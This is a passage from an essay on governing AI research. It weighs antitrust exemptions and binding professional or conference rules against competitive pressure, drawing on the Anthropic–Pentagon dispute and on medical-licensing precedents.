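Guidance from regulators would help less than an exemption passed by Congress. Regulators can say which agreements they will not challenge, but that does not stop private plaintiffs, such as the subscribers, from suing. But an exemption wide enough to cover every safety agreement could also protect companies that used safety as an excuse to keep prices high or keep out new competitors.

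### The case for binding rules

The best argument for binding rules is that people who want to act well are afraid of being the only ones who do. In July 2026, senior employees of several leading AI companies signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms on its own, it lost the work to a competitor almost immediately. The employees who supported Anthropic wrote that the Pentagon's strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand".

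If one rule covered researchers at all the companies, they would know where the others stood. If staff at OpenAI, xAI and Google had been under the same professional duty as staff at Anthropic, the Pentagon would have found it harder to replace one company with another. Engineers could also tell a manager that they would lose their standing in the profession if they did the work, which is easier than saying the manager is wrong.

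Bodies that can impose serious penalties have sometimes changed conduct without imposing them. In 2007 North Carolina's medical board halted executions before it had disciplined anyone, and in 2015 the Pentagon withdrew psychologists from detention work partly because they might lose their licences. Supporters of binding rules can add that the alternative, legislation, is slow. As of April 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service, Congress had passed no law on the Defense Department's use of AI models or on how reliable the models must be.

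### The case against

Those successes depended on licences, or the fear of losing them, and no AI body can revoke a licence. A conference can reject a paper, which is a serious penalty for a student but has little effect on a company that never meant to publish. Conference rules would therefore mainly affect universities, while the most capable systems come from companies that keep much of their work secret. The rules might also encourage secrecy if researchers who expected a rejection stopped submitting work that others could have examined.

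Authors can also take a paper elsewhere. If NeurIPS refused research on some kind of weapon, a defence conference would probably accept it, and China is already trying to make its own AI conferences more competitive. The major conferences could adopt the same rule together, but that would need far more agreement than they have reached on ethics sections, and joint action by rivals draws the closest scrutiny under antitrust law.

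The Anthropic case supports this side too. The company had lawyers, money and a product the military wanted to use, and it still has not got the designation removed. A society of volunteers that told its members to refuse the same work would have much less bargaining power.

Another difficulty is that researchers who train large models disagree about whether the models could do serious harm at all, whereas a physician who starts an intravenous line at an execution knows the prisoner will die. A researcher who thinks the danger is imaginary will see expulsion as punishment for a scientific opinion. This is a strong objection to any rule that requires members to believe in a particular danger.

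Supporters can partly answer this objection by making the rule require testing. Someone who thinks a model is harmless should expect it to pass, and would lose only the time the test takes. This works only if both camps trust the test. Fujimoto and Benz, who want much more control over military AI, concede that methods for looking inside a model do not yet give conclusive evidence that experts would universally accept. Until they do, a professional body that wanted to expel someone for skipping an agreed evaluation would first have to show that its members had agreed on one.
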